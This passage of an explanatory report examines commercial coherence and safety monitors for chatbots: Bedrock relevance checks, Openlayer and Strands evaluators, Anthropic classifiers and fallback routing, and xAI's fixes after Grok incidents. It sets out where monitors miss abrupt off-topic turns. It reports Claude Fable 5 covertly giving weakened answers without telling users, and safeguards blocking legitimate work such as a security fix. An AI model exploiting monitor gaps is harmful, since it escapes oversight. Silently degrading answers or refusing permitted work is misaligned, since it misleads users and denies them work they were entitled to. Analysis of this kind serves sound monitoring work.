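Some commercial products come closer to measuring coherence. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, offers a check that scores each reply for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains the scores with the question "What is the capital of Japan?" and a reference text that names the capitals of Japan and the UK. "The capital of Japan is London" scores low on grounding because it contradicts the reference text. "The capital of UK is London" is true but scores low on relevance because it does not answer the question.

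The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversations. When a reply scores below the minimum, the service can replace it with a fixed message or just report the score.

The relevance score could miss abrupt turns like those in Grok's South African replies, because Bedrock divides a long reply into chunks and treats the whole reply as relevant if any one chunk is. Grok's HBO answer could pass, for example, because it began with a short relevant reply. The rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a reply contains the answer, but a monitor for abrupt turns needs to raise an alarm if even one chunk is irrelevant.

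Streaming also makes irrelevant replies harder to block. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock's default mode holds back each chunk of text until the checks on it have finished. But a reply counts as irrelevant only if every chunk is, so Bedrock may not detect an irrelevant reply until after the user has read it. An operator who wants to block these replies reliably has to wait for the complete text before delivering it.

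The check also requires a reference text, such as a bank's list of fees, which open-ended chat usually lacks. It accepts at most 1,000 characters for the user's question and 5,000 for the reply. AWS's documentation includes no recall or false positive rate. AWS advises customers who switch between the check's two versions to test their thresholds on their own data.

The basic version supports English, French and Spanish, but not conversational uses. The newer version supports conversation and more languages. An operator can use these lists to see where the scores should work, but support for a language does not mean that the product compares the reply's language with the user's and stops a mismatch.

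Bedrock's topic filters can act before delivery in the default mode. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks topic first, using a fast classifier to decide whether content concerns biology before one that needs more compute examines it. Such filters work when someone can name the forbidden subject in advance. That is easier for an assistant with a narrow job than for a general chatbot, whose operators would not have thought to forbid South African farm attacks.

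### Coherence tests on recorded conversations

Products that score coherence directly usually work on recorded conversations. Openlayer, which provides tests for AI systems, has a language model read a complete session and rate it from 0 to 1. The rating depends on whether replies follow from the user's messages, the conversation is easy to follow, each reply is well structured, and topic changes feel smooth. Because the score covers the whole session, a single very bad reply might barely lower it.

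Strands Agents' *Coherence Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, avoids this problem by rating only the latest turn, with the earlier conversation as context. Its scale has five levels, from 0 (completely incoherent) to 1 (fully coherent). A reply passes if it scores at least 0.5, the level for replies with "both coherent and incoherent elements". Grok's HBO answer fits that description fairly well, so a developer looking for abrupt turns should raise the pass mark to 0.75.

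| Check | What it examines | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety classifiers | The exchange, for prohibited content | Before or during the reply |
| Bedrock topic filters | The text, for listed subjects | Before delivery in the default mode |
| Bedrock relevance check | The reply and the user's question | Before delivery, but possibly too late for a streamed reply |
| Strands Agents' coherence evaluator | The latest turn and the conversation before it | Afterwards, on recorded runs |
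| Openlayer's session coherence test | The complete session | Afterwards |

A developer could call a judge like the Strands evaluator before showing each reply, but each reply would then arrive later. No provider appears to have published recall or false positive figures for a coherence monitor that runs before delivery. Bedrock's relevance check is the nearest commercial equivalent, and its accuracy on abrupt turns is unknown.

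### Wrongful blocking in 2026

The low flag rate on Sonnet 4.5 did not carry over to Anthropic's later models. Even for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledges in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that the classifiers can block legitimate requests. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of reported false positives after that model came out with a new classifier.

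Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, drew more complaints. An immunologist reported that it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The headline's percentage is hard to compare with 0.05% because a session can contain many queries.

Anthropic had expected many false alarms. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic, while a user with a harmless question would still get an answer from a less capable model. An operator of a coherence monitor must also weigh misses against false alarms, but a missed abrupt turn does far less harm, so few such turns could justify blocking a whole subject.

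In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the same figure a month later, but for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different quantity. In the same announcement, Anthropic promises about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards in each session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that allows the newer model to look for software vulnerabilities, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean the safeguards have become more accurate.

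Complaints continued in November with techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer who had asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to submit identity documents and wait several business days. This is one angry account, but it shows that a false alarm can stop the tool after it has found a problem but before it has fixed it.

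Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash from researchers, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

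A coherence monitor that silently replaces gibberish with a proper answer is quite different, because the user gets a better reply. But if the replacement comes from a weaker model, the operator should disclose this. The 0.03% figure suggests that hidden substitutions can cause anger even when they are rare.

### How a service recovers from a flag

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens after a classifier stops a reply. The refusal can arrive before any text or partway through the reply. Software developers can have the service automatically send the request to another model, and the response then names the model that answered.

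If the reply was already streaming, the second model continues from the text written so far. For incoherent turns, this would be a mistake unless the service first removed the broken passage. If the reply was not streaming, the second model starts again without the partial text, which is safer for gibberish.

After a switch, the service tries to keep the conversation on the second model for about an hour. This approach would also suit a server fault, but when the second model is overloaded, the user receives the refusal instead. An outbreak of gibberish could produce thousands of extra requests within minutes, so an operator would need spare capacity in advance.

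Anthropic's billing rules offer indirect evidence about false alarms. The company charges for refusals that arrive before any text in three categories, including biology, where it says it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not among them. The documentation gives no false-positive rates for any category.

### Providers' changes after the incidents

After Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025, xAI said it would publish the chatbot's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that people could comment on every change. Engadget reports that xAI also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, because whoever made the change behind those replies had bypassed the existing process. Another unapproved edit had affected Grok's answers that February.

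Both measures make a bad prompt less likely, but neither would catch gibberish from a faulty server. The round-the-clock team that xAI promised could respond to any kind of fault, but only after Grok had replied. The team was meant to handle answers that automated systems had missed, but xAI did not explain in its announcement what those systems checked or how often they missed something.

Grok's gibberish in August 2026 tested these arrangements, and the visible response was poor. Users noticed the problem on a Wednesday morning, and the Grok account posted about a "glitch" on Thursday morning (Сизов, 2026, *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*). xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Gizmodo reported that one user found Grok's source links led to research sites on reinforcement learning. A monitor that checks only the prose would miss this.

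The status page that showed no incidents may still have been accurate if it tracked only whether the servers responded, since a server can respond with incoherent text. Engineers could measure whether replies make sense by adding the share that a coherence monitor flags. Users had to regenerate broken replies by hand, but a monitor could have done this before users saw them.
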